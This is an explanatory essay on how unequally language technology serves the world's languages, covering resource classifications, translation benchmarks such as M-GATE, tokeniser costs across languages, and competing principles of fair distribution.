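# Unequal language technology across the world's languages: fairness and the limits of typological diversity

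## Languages, language technology and the fairness question

People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but language technology, such as software for translation, speech transcription, search and chat, works well in only a small share of them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests this software, increasingly call this unfair, and many respond by testing their systems on languages with very different grammars. Judging whether such testing addresses the unfairness requires a little knowledge of machine learning and linguistics.

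### How a system learns a language, and how researchers test it

A language model, the program inside most current translators and chatbots, starts with no knowledge of any language. It learns from large amounts of text, not from grammar rules that developers write. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. This text is called unlabelled data and can come from any web page. Many tasks also need labelled data, in which a person has attached the right answer to each example, such as a Swahili translation to an English sentence.

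The amount of text available in a language depends on how much of it is on the web. Twenty languages account for about 90% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to *BYOL* by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). *Structural Silence* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which English started far ahead: more text generally yields better models, better models attract users and research money, and these lead to further development.

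To find out whether a system works, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. For translation, the items are sentences that people have already translated, and the score measures how close the system's output is to the human translation. The translation benchmark FLORES-200 covers 195 languages, according to *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024). TyDiQA, a benchmark for question answering, covers 11. If a system fails in a language outside the benchmark, the scores will not show it.

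### Why a "language-independent" method may still suit English best

Because nobody writes grammar into such systems, developers have often advertised their methods as language-independent. They reason that the same program, given enough Turkish, will learn it as well as it learned English. The linguist Emily Bender criticized this reasoning in two papers that the field still cites.

The main example in Bender (2009), *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, is the n-gram model, which was standard at the time. It predicts the next word from counts of how often short runs of words occur. The model has no linguistics built into it, but it does well in English partly because English words change their form very little and come in a fairly fixed order.

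Inflection changes a word's form to mark such things as number or case. English expresses "from our houses" in three common words, so the model has plenty of counts for each. Turkish uses one word, *evlerimizden*, made up of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-imiz* (our) and *-den* (from). A model that counts whole words treats this as a single rare item and cannot use its counts for *ev* in other sentences. It therefore extracts less about Turkish from the same amount of text. Free word order causes a similar loss, since two words that belong together may be too far apart for a short run of words to contain both. Bender later conceded, however, that order within phrases stays fairly stable even in languages with free word order overall.

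Bender's second case is a 2007 program by Dasgupta and Ng that splits words into their parts. It scored 79.4 out of 100 for English on a combined measure of accuracy, but 66.2 for Turkish and 66.5 for Finnish. The program recognises an ending when the rest of the word also occurs alone, as *walk* does beside *walked*, and Turkish and Finnish verbs occur without endings much less often. Turkish endings also change their vowels to match the root (*ev-ler*, houses, but *at-lar*, horses), so the program may treat one plural ending as two different endings. Bender offered this as a likely explanation for the lower scores but ran no experiment to confirm it.

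*On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (Bender, 2011) sets a standard for showing that a system is language-independent. The system must perform equally or nearly equally well across languages, not merely be applicable to them. To show this, developers need to test it on languages they did not use while building it, drawn from different families and with different grammars. Bender found that two of 217 papers from two conferences in 2008 and 2009 tested their systems this way. Of the 45 papers at the second conference that studied only English, 33 never directly stated that the language was English.

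Bender acknowledged that a language can pose a harder problem for a particular task. English spelling, for instance, is harder to convert to sounds than German or Dutch spelling. The evidence on whether inflected text is harder to model has shifted. In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018), Cotterell and colleagues trained models on the same content in several European languages and found worse predictions for the highly inflected ones, a difference that essentially disappeared when they removed the inflections. In *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019), much the same group extended the work to 69 languages and could not reproduce the link with inflection.

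In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen looked for the cause of the gap between languages like English and languages like Turkish. Equalising the amount of training data narrowed the gap more than anything else they tried, but only after they corrected for some languages needing more storage than others for the same content. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, so files of equal size can contain unequal amounts of text. Shani, Reif and colleagues reviewed this literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) and came to a similar view, though they give more weight to how software splits words into fragments before training. A grammatical feature can seem to harm performance under one splitting method, and that effect can largely disappear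 under another.

These findings count against the idea that Turkish is inherently hard for a machine. They count less against Bender, who blamed the design of the systems rather than the language, but they do suggest a different cause. If the problem lies mostly in the quantity and encoding of data, grammar matters indirectly, which affects how much anyone should expect from choosing test languages by their grammar.

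### Family, type and resources

A language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor. German, Dutch and Hindi all belong to the Indo-European family; Basque has no known relatives and makes up a family by itself. Linguistic typology compares languages by structure, whatever their ancestry. English and Dutch have prepositions, words like "from" that come before the noun, while Hindi and Japanese put such words after it ("house from"). Hindi is related to Dutch and not to Japanese, but in this respect it is more like Japanese. Joseph Greenberg, who pioneered modern typology in the 1950s and 1960s, found that such traits are correlated. For example, languages that place the verb before its object tend to have prepositions. The Grambank database records 195 grammatical features, such as whether a language has definite articles, for 2,467 language varieties.

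A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data for building systems. Zamir and colleagues point out that current language models support one such language, Chichewa, poorly, even though people in Malawi largely use Chichewa and other local languages in everyday life and fewer than 4% of the population speak English. Low-resource languages don't always have few speakers. The same paper contrasts Icelandic, which has a small population of speakers but a strong web presence, with Saraiki, which has millions of speakers but very little text online.

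Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers on low-resource languages for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) and found no agreed meaning. The term most often meant a shortage of data, but in some papers it meant missing software tools, few native speakers or a lack of trained researchers. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) adds that the phrase makes a circumstance sound like a permanent trait. Chichewa, for example, is low-resource because of its circumstances, not because of anything in the language itself.

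### The six classes of Joshi and colleagues

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to classify languages by the data available for them. It measures labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counts as one regardless of size, because tasks need very different amounts of data, from millions of sentence pairs for translation to perhaps a hundred thousand examples for question answering. On these two measures, the languages fall into six groups.

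| Class | Data in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
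| 4, Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Abundant data of both kinds | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The table covers 2,485 languages and leaves out well over half of the world's languages. By Joshi and colleagues' figures, Dutch had less than twice as many native speakers as Somali (about 29 million and 18 million), but it had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. The catalogues held 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali data.

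The paper also linked the amount of data available for languages to their grammar. Of the 1,139 feature values in an older typological database, 549 occurred only in languages of classes 0 to 2, the classes with the least data. Amharic has nine of these neglected values, while its relative Arabic has none. In a test of matching sentences across languages, the error rate was 60.7% from English to Amharic and 7.8% from English to Arabic. Joshi and colleagues attributed this difference to the neglected features, but Arabic also has far more data than Amharic, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

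Papers from 2026 still use the classes, but mainly as labels. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) chose 16 target languages to span classes 0 to 4, but had to leave one of them, Ayacucho Quechua, unclassified. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of recorded speech in 37 languages, lists each language's class, with a dash where the 2020 list has no entry. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) and *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, both merge the six classes into three groups: low-resource (0 to 2), mid-resource (3) and high-resource (4 and 5). For languages without a class, *MLAIRE* uses the number of publicly available translated sentence pairs and treats those with fewer than a million as low-resource.

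The taxonomy has also become dated. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues that Wikipedia is a poor guide to how much African-language text exists and proposes reclassifying languages by Common Crawl. Zamir and colleagues still call the taxonomy a foundational reference, but replace it with four tiers based on the number of words each language has in a cleaned web collection. Languages with up to 5 million words are extreme-low, those with up to 2 billion are low, those with up to 100 billion are mid, and the rest are high.

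The classes also group together languages in very different situations, which newer counts would not fix. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) are both in class 1, but Nigatu and colleagues point out that Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. Greenland's government and a Cherokee language programme presumably want different things from software.

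### From unequal access to diverse grammars

The case for typologically diverse testing as a matter of fairness runs in four steps:

1. Access to language technology is unequal across languages.
2. This inequality is unfair.
3. Researchers and companies should therefore test systems on, and build them for, more kinds of language.
4. Choosing languages with diverse grammars achieves this.

Writers seldom set out the whole chain. *Leveraging Linguistic Typology for Fairer Multilingual Language Technology* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract, comes close. Its title mentions fairness, but its text argues only that skewed samples make systems look better than they are.

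Few people deny that access to language technology is unequal, but researchers disagree about whether the gap is widening. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts published models and datasets and finds the divide widening, while *M-GATE* (2026) scores translations and finds low-resource languages catching up. Both can be right, since a few large multilingual systems could improve in Nepali while developers release thousands more models for English.

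Occhini and colleagues treat the inequality as a question of social justice and appeal to the rights of Indigenous peoples to use and pass on their languages. But one can want broader testing for other reasons. Bender's in 2011 were mostly practical and scientific: cheaper development, wider reach, and better knowledge of human language. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* also observes that people do not seek computational resources for every language. If no speaker wants a gap closed, it is not obviously an injustice. Calling the inequality unfair therefore requires a standard of fairness, and equal performance for every language is only one candidate.

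The call to test and build technology for more languages has powerful backers. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI laboratories, adopted a five-year goal of helping more than 3 billion people use AI in their own language, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). Nigatu and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind the call. They warn that a drive to include languages without regard to what their speakers need can lead to exploitative data collection and to tools that do not meet those needs. Testing alone also does not help speakers. A benchmark in Somali may show that a translator fails, but Somali speakers gain nothing until somebody fixes it.

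Most of the technical dispute concerns grammar. Supporters of testing on grammatically diverse languages reason that a system that handles many grammatical patterns will probably handle languages outside the test. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers that claimed a typologically diverse set of languages, but no shared definition of the term. One of these sets was English, French and Spanish. Some critics see this as a flaw in method that researchers can fix by measuring diversity when they select languages. Those who trace the gaps between languages to data and encoding doubt the approach more fundamentally, because a sample can vary widely in grammar and still miss what separates well-served languages from badly served ones. Others object that grammar leaves out culture, dialect and what speakers want. Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and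 colleagues, who built one of the most systematic methods for choosing languages by grammar, accept much of this criticism. They call performance across grammatical types "only a fragment of multilingually fair NLP".

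## How unequally language technology is distributed

The number of languages a translator supports is a poor measure of inequality, because a nearly useless system counts as much as a good one and a language with 300 speakers counts as much as Mandarin. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) proposed a measure that includes both the quality of the technology and the number of speakers. Their scores describe the systems of that time and are now out of date, but anyone can apply the measure to new results.

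### Quality weighted by demand

The measure begins with utility, which is how well a technology works in a language relative to how well it could work:

u = score in the language ÷ best possible score

The best possible score on a yes-or-no task is 100% correct. Translation has no such natural maximum, so Blasi and colleagues used the best published result for any language pair, a BLEU score of 70 for translation between Serbian and Croatian. BLEU measures how much a system's wording overlaps with a human translation. Serbian and Croatian are so alike that few other pairs could come near 70, so this choice of maximum lowers most translation utilities.

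The second ingredient is demand. On one view, demand for technology in a language grows with the number of people who speak it, so Hindi should count for far more than Icelandic. On another, every language should count the same. The measure covers both views, and everything between them, by raising the number of speakers n to a power τ (the Greek letter tau). The weight d of a language is its share of the total:

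d = n^τ ÷ (the sum of n^τ over all languages)

When τ is 1, weights are proportional to speakers. When τ is 0, every language has the same weight, because any number to the power 0 is 1. At 0.5 the weights follow square roots, so a language with a hundred times the speakers of another has ten times the weight. The global score is then the weighted sum of the utilities, with one term per language:

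M = d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + d₃u₃ + …

M is 0 if the technology works for nobody and 1 if it works perfectly in every language. Suppose there are only three languages. A has 100 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, B has 10 million and 0.5, and C has 1 million and 0.1.

| τ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Global score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.223 | 0.071 | 0.75 |
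| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

The technology is the same in all three rows, but it looks fairly good when we count people and only half as good as it could be when we count languages.

The choice of τ also affects which language a developer should improve next. If the developer could make the technology perfect in only one of the three languages, M would rise by that language's weight times the gap between its current utility and 1. At τ = 1 the best choice is A, which adds 0.090, compared with 0.045 for B and 0.008 for C. At τ = 0.5 the best choice is B, which adds 0.112, and at τ = 0 it is C, which adds 0.30. With these numbers, B replaces A as the best choice when τ falls below about 0.70, and C replaces B below about 0.26.

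Blasi and colleagues found the same shift in real data. Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish already have fairly good technology, but weighting by number of speakers still puts them near the top of the list because a small improvement reaches so many people. Intermediate values of τ favour languages that are both large and badly served, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba, Kurdish and Oromo. Values near 0 favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami in Scandinavia and Warlpiri in Australia. Data cannot settle which τ is right, because that depends on whether fairness is owed to speakers or to languages.

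The formula also leaves out cost. Raising C from 0.1 to 1 might take a decade of collecting text and recordings, while raising A from 0.9 to 1 might take a few months or be impossible. A funder who used M to set priorities would also need cost estimates for each language, and nobody has good ones.

Two other simplifications matter more than they seem to. Blasi and colleagues treat usefulness as proportional to a system's score, though they acknowledge that it may not be. A translation that scores half as well as another may be much less than half as useful, because a reader cannot tell which parts are wrong. Blasi and colleagues also assume that each language has a standard form that suits all its speakers. This did not always hold in the few cases they could check. For example, question answering gave Swahili speakers on the Tanzanian coast about 10% less utility than speakers in Kenya.

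The simplest version of the measure assigns a utility of 0 to languages that nobody has tested, and this assumption has the largest effect on the results. It is crude but often reasonable, since a system trained only on the languages of Wikipedia would be useless for a language written in a script it had never encountered. But it means that when τ is 0, which gives every language equal weight, M mostly reflects how many languages researchers have tested. In 2021 the published results for translation to or from English covered 101 languages. Translation out of English scored 0.25 when languages were weighted by number of speakers, and about 0.005 when they were weighted equally.

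### Why some languages get more research than others

If researchers followed demand, languages with more speakers would have proportionally more papers about them. Blasi and colleagues tested this by searching more than 60,000 NLP papers for the names of languages. They then compared how well the number of people who use a language and the size of the economy associated with it predict the number of papers about it.

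To estimate a language's economic weight, the researchers gave each community of speakers a share of its country's gross domestic product (GDP) equal to its share of the population. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers, for example, are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This probably overstates the economic weight of minorities who earn less than the national average.

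GDP clearly predicts how much research a language receives better than its number of speakers does. The best of nine statistical models used GDP to predict both whether a language appears in any papers and how many it appears in. A model that used speaker numbers for both had a predictive score 69.8 points lower, with a standard error of 13.2. Speaker numbers are still useful, since a model with neither predictor scored 437.1 points lower than the best model. The two predictors overlap heavily because a language with more speakers usually has a larger economy behind it. The analysis does not establish that money causes the research, though it would be surprising if money had nothing to do with it.

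For example, the paper estimates from population figures that demand for translation to and from English is almost equal for German (30.4 million people) and Malayalam, a language of southern India (30.7 million). It reports finding 25 studies of translation from German into English and 33 from English into German, but none in either direction for Malayalam.

Researchers also have little professional reason to correct this, at least as far as citations go. The number of languages in a paper did not help to predict how often it was cited, whatever its year, venue or subfield.

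### Where models and datasets go

Occhini and colleagues counted models and datasets on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, using archived copies of the site from each December since 2020. Their count covers 6,003 living and extinct languages, each with at least one documented word and a known location.

They ranked the languages by number of models and fitted a power law, a curve in which the count falls by a fixed factor every time the rank doubles:

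models at rank k = C ÷ k^α

Here C is a constant and α sets how steep the fall is. With α = 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law, the second language on the list has half as many models as the first, and the tenth has a tenth as many. One curve did not fit the whole list, so the analysis uses two, which meet near rank 116, at Maithili, a language of India and Nepal. For languages ranked above Maithili, α is 0.89, so going ten times further down the list cuts the expected number of models to about an eighth. For those ranked below it, α is 1.69, and the same step cuts the number to about a fiftieth.

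Occhini and colleagues interpret the bend as a social threshold. Almost all the languages above it are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, publishers and administrations that produce text in them. The languages below it mostly lack that support. The statistics show only that the slope changes, but the explanation is plausible.

English does not fit the curve at all. It has about ten times as many models as its rank predicts.

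A second summary measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. For resources across languages it is 0.910. However, this figure counts a multilingual model once for each language it lists, and a single model can list a hundred. When only models and datasets made for one language are counted, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.966. Most languages far down the list are there because of multilingual systems that may handle them badly.

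Speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation in how many models a language has, when both quantities are on a logarithmic scale. This comparison covers 1,732 languages, all with at least one model. On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. The paper calls this link weak, and removing the 20 most widely spoken languages changes it little.

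Some of the exceptions are large. Breton, spoken by about 200,000 people in north-western France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria. Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, has one model. Nigerian Pidgin (about 85 million) and Wu Chinese (about 80 million) have ten each, although these two only just meet the paper's threshold for an unusually low count. Finnish, several Sámi languages, Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have far more models than their speaker numbers predict. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to European support for minority languages in the case of Finnish and Sámi, and to academic prestige and copyright-free texts for the other three.

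These speaker figures call for some caution because they come from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, and combine first-language and second-language speakers. The paper's figure of about 80 million for Hakka Chinese looks high and may count people of Hakka descent rather than people who speak the language. But the comparison of Breton with Igbo does not depend on precise numbers. Igbo has about 155 times as many speakers as Breton on these figures, and it would still have almost 40 times as many if the Igbo figure were halved and the Breton figure doubled.

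A country's wealth does not guarantee that its languages are covered. At least one model exists for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. This is consistent with the finding about GDP, because that analysis used the total economic weight of each language community, not income per person. A language with a few hundred speakers has a tiny economy behind it even in a wealthy country.

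Still, speakers' living conditions do seem to matter. In a further analysis, Occhini and colleagues found that local income, education and internet access helped to predict the number of models independently of existing text and data. They based EQUATE, their index of which languages are ready for development, on this result. Having a Bible translation was also a strong predictor. For many small languages, the Bible is the largest text with a matching version in other languages, and developers can train a translation model on it.

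The paper's claim that the divide is widening rests largely on growth in the number of models. English has gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom gain about four. A gap between two counts grows even if both increase at the same percentage rate, so these figures are stronger evidence about absolute numbers than about shares. They are also weak evidence of how much speakers benefit. The paper notes that English already has so many capable systems that another adds almost nothing, whereas a first working model in an unserved language could add a great deal.

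The main limit of the analysis is that counting models measures effort, not quality. A model on Hugging Face shows that somebody tried to build something for a language, but it may work badly or not at all. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no available measure could establish quality for this many languages. One reason is that many languages have no benchmarks. The researchers searched NLP papers for benchmarks and found that, when languages are ranked by number of models, a language's chance of having even one benchmark falls below 50% at rank 196. For the thousands of languages ranked lower, hardly anyone knows how well the technology works.

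### How well current models handle different languages

Where tests exist, they show large gaps that are closing for some languages. *M-GATE*, a benchmark that the language-services company RWS published in August 2026, covers 53 models, the newest from June 2026. In its translation test, a model translates English sentences into another language and then back into English. Three AI judges from different companies compare the result with the original and rate how much of the meaning survived. The ratings are then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The test uses the same English sentences for every language, so its scores can be compared across languages, unlike most multilingual scores.

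The judges seem reliable enough for this purpose. Three professional linguists rated 300 of the same pairs, and their average rating correlated with the judges' average at 0.78. Agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones, because the judges only compare English with English. Round-trip translation has known weaknesses, however, because two errors can cancel out and the score does not show whether meaning was lost in translating from English or back into it.

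On the harder half of the sentences, the average score across all models was 0.89 for Portuguese, 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The strongest models do much better than these averages. The table gives scores for two of them, including GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, a setting in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

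| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Tigrinya | 10 | 0.001% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
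| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | under 1 | 0.001% | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Icelandic and Maltese have essentially caught up with German in these models, though both have very few speakers. Maltese also has very little text on the web, but it is an official language of the European Union, and *M-GATE* suggests that carefully prepared translations and steady public investment make up for this. Khmer and Tigrinya have come close to German. Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Quechua remain far behind even in the best systems.

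The amount of web text in a language is still the best predictor of how well language technology will perform in it. Across the 29 languages in the translation test, a language's average score correlates at 0.86 with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. The relationship holds within and outside the Indo-European family, so it is not simply a difference between European languages and the rest. This fits Arnett and Bergen's earlier finding that the amount of data explains more of the performance gap than grammar does.

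Indonesian does not fit that explanation well. It has far more speakers than Icelandic and almost thirty times the share of web text, but it scores much lower. Finnish, with a 0.37% share, reaches only 0.78 in GPT-5.5 with high reasoning. *M-GATE* warns that its scores reflect both the model's capability and the difficulty of carrying meaning between English and a given language. Grammar may be part of that difficulty. Finnish and Indonesian each have one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a good translation can lose the distinction, and the model then has to guess it when translating back into English. Many of the hardest sentences depend on who did what to whom. The benchmark does not test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the apparent gap comes from the test itself, and a Finnish reader would never notice it.

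Newer models also do better on the lowest-resource languages. *M-GATE* fitted trend lines to scores by release date. Over about two years, the average for its ten lowest-resource languages rose substantially, from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the low-resource group. The gap narrowed partly because high-resource languages had little room left to improve, and the early end of the trend is uncertain because few of the models date from before 2025.

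That progress is very uneven between companies. In Khmer, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning scores 0.86 and Mistral Large 3 scores 0.39. Mistral Medium 3.5 without reasoning scores only 0.03 in Khmer, so almost nothing is preserved in the round trip, though it scores 0.84 in German. A German speaker can therefore choose between these models mostly on price and taste, but for a Khmer speaker the choice determines whether the technology works.

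*M-GATE* also leaves out most of the languages that are worst off. It includes only languages with a settled written standard and a recognised authority on grammar, which excludes Kurdish because it has two standards and two scripts. Every included language functions at least at the provincial level, and most function at the national level. Such languages tend to be above the bend that Occhini and colleagues found. A gap can therefore close among the languages in *M-GATE* without any improvement for thousands of others.

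Blasi and colleagues' measure, applied to the scores of GPT-5.5 with high reasoning and the benchmark's own speaker totals, gives 0.87 when languages are weighted by number of speakers and 0.82 when all 29 count equally. By these figures, inequality is modest. Extending the equal weighting to 7,000 languages, with a utility of 0 for those without a test, lowers the score to about 0.003. The true figure must be higher, since the model surely handles many untested languages, but nobody can say by how much.

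Translation requires a model both to understand a language and to write it. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* tests understanding alone. Five models read the same articles, professionally translated by humans into different languages, and answered the same questions in English. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.078 (about 17%) lower across 16 other languages. The drop tended to be larger for languages in lower resource classes.

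However, most of that loss appears as soon as the text is not in English. Portuguese, included as a well-resourced comparison, lost 0.061, and the 16 target languages lost only 0.016 more on average. Swahili lost less than Portuguese. For reading, then, the main divide in this experiment is between English and the other languages. The size of the gap also depends on the questions. It was 0.152 on questions that people had written for human readers, almost double the figure for questions generated for the study. Together with the round-trip results, this suggests that current models are considerably better at reading many low-resource languages than at writing them, although the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

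### Why the same text costs more in some languages

A language model may cost more to use in some languages than in others, even where its quality is equal. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. If most of that text is English, common English words each get their own token, while a Khmer word may be split into many.

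This matters because companies charge by the token. Models also write their answers one token at a time, so an answer with more tokens takes longer. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so it can read less of a document in a language whose text splits into more tokens. *M-GATE* calls the result a "multilingual tax" and traces the idea to two 2023 papers, one by Ahia and colleagues and one by Petrov and colleagues.

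The benchmark's 2026 measurements show that the gap between languages is still large. For each model, the benchmark divides the number of characters in sentences from 30 languages by the number of tokens that the provider reported. Mistral's tokeniser fits 4.6 characters into a token in English. Khmer needs 13.1 times as many tokens per character, or almost three tokens for each character. Computers store a Khmer character as three bytes, so the tokeniser seems to have almost no Khmer in its vocabulary and to fall back on single bytes.

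The same arithmetic for other companies gives the following figures for a text of 10,000 characters, which is a few pages.

| Tokeniser | English characters per token | Khmer multiplier | Tokens, English text | Tokens, Khmer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2,100 | 6,300 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5 and 4.6) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 2,400 | 11,200 |
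| Anthropic (Claude 4.7 and 4.8) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3,200 | 11,300 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 13.1 | 2,200 | 28,500 |

If every company charged $1 per million tokens, a health service that processed a billion characters of Khmer would pay about $500 with Google's tokeniser and $2,850 with Mistral's. A billion characters of English would cost a little over $200 with either. Companies actually charge different prices per token, which would change the bills but not the ratio between Khmer and English within one company.

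Delay varies in the same way. At 100 tokens per second, a model with Mistral's tokeniser takes about 2 seconds to write a 1,000-character answer in English and 28 seconds in Khmer. If such a model can hold 100,000 tokens at once, it has room for about 460,000 characters of English (a long book) or 35,000 of Khmer (a long article).

The sentences were not translations of each other, so the multipliers compare the cost per character, not the cost of saying the same thing. A Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, so although Chinese costs between 2.5 and 4.7 times as much per character, the premium on a whole document is much smaller. For scripts no more compact than the Latin alphabet, the premiums per character and per document should be roughly equal. The sixfold difference between Google and Mistral is unaffected, since both tokenisers split the same Khmer sentences.

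The ratio of a language's token count to English's can also mislead, because it can fall when speakers of that language are no better off. Between Claude 4.6 and Claude 4.7, the ratio for Khmer fell from 4.7 to 3.5 because Anthropic's newer tokeniser splits English into more tokens. Khmer needed about as many tokens as before.

It is less clear whether heavy splitting also makes models less accurate. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* found no conclusive link between the number of pieces per word and the loss of comprehension. Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenisers split Khmer identically and more heavily than any others in the benchmark, and models from both companies are among the weakest Khmer translators. Yet Mistral Large 3 scores 0.39 and Mistral Medium 3.5 scores 0.03 with the same tokeniser, so splitting alone cannot explain the poor translations. A company that collects little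 Khmer text would probably end up with both a poor tokeniser and a poor translator.

Speakers of some languages also have to pay more to get a better translation. GPT-5.5 scores 0.91 for German with or without reasoning, so a German speaker loses nothing by using the cheaper setting. For Quechua, reasoning raises the score from 0.38 to 0.64, but the customer has to pay for the extra tokens and wait for them. Across all the configurations in *M-GATE*, the rank correlation between translation score and the cost of the run was 0.71. Even with the expensive setting of GPT-5.5, a Quechua speaker still gets a much worse translation than a German speaker gets with the cheap one.

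## What a fair distribution across languages would be

A Quechua speaker who pays more than a German speaker for a worse translation seems to have a complaint, but people disagree about the remedy. Depending on its view of fairness, a company could bring Quechua up to the level of German, bring it up to a lower level that is good enough for most purposes, or spend the money on Bengali instead and help far more people.

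The disagreement is partly over whether developers owe fairness to speakers or to languages, a question Blasi and colleagues left open with their exponent τ. Giving every language equal weight makes each speaker of a language with 3,000 speakers count 100,000 times as much as each speaker of one with 300 million. This is hard to defend if fairness is owed to individual people, but easier if what matters is the survival of a language and its culture, since serving more people elsewhere does not replace a language that has died out.

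*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) treats languages as the recipients, partly because treating speakers as the recipients would require measuring how useful a system is to them, which benchmarks do not do. Researchers have standard tests for software that judges whether one sentence follows from another, but a predictive keyboard may be far more useful to a community.

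### A choice between three systems

Suppose that a developer can release only one of three systems, and that their scores in languages X, Y and Z are as follows.

| System | X | Y | Z | Average | Lowest score | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 35 | 70 | 35 | 0.190 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 54 | 68 | 54 | 0.085 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, would choose A if each language had the same weight, because A has the higher average across languages. But B has the higher average per speaker if X and Y have equally many speakers and Z has more than about 40% of all speakers.

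Someone who gives priority to the worst served would choose B, because its lowest score is higher than that of either alternative. This rule, often called max-min, is the extreme case of giving extra weight to gains for the badly served. A more moderate view still counts gains to others, and on that view B overtakes A once a point in Z counts for about a third more than a point in X or Y.

Someone who cares only about equality would choose C. The Gini coefficient for n languages, with their scores sorted from the lowest, y₁, to the highest, yₙ, is

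G = [n + 1 − 2 × (n·y₁ + (n − 1)·y₂ + … + 1·yₙ) ÷ (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)] ÷ n

For B this is (4 − 2 × 382 ÷ 204) ÷ 3, or about 0.085. For C it is exactly 0. Yet C is worse than B in every language, so switching from B to C would harm everyone. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the general objection that strict equality requires an equal distribution even where an unequal one would make everybody better off. Few people would accept that requirement, so low inequality makes sense only as one consideration among several.

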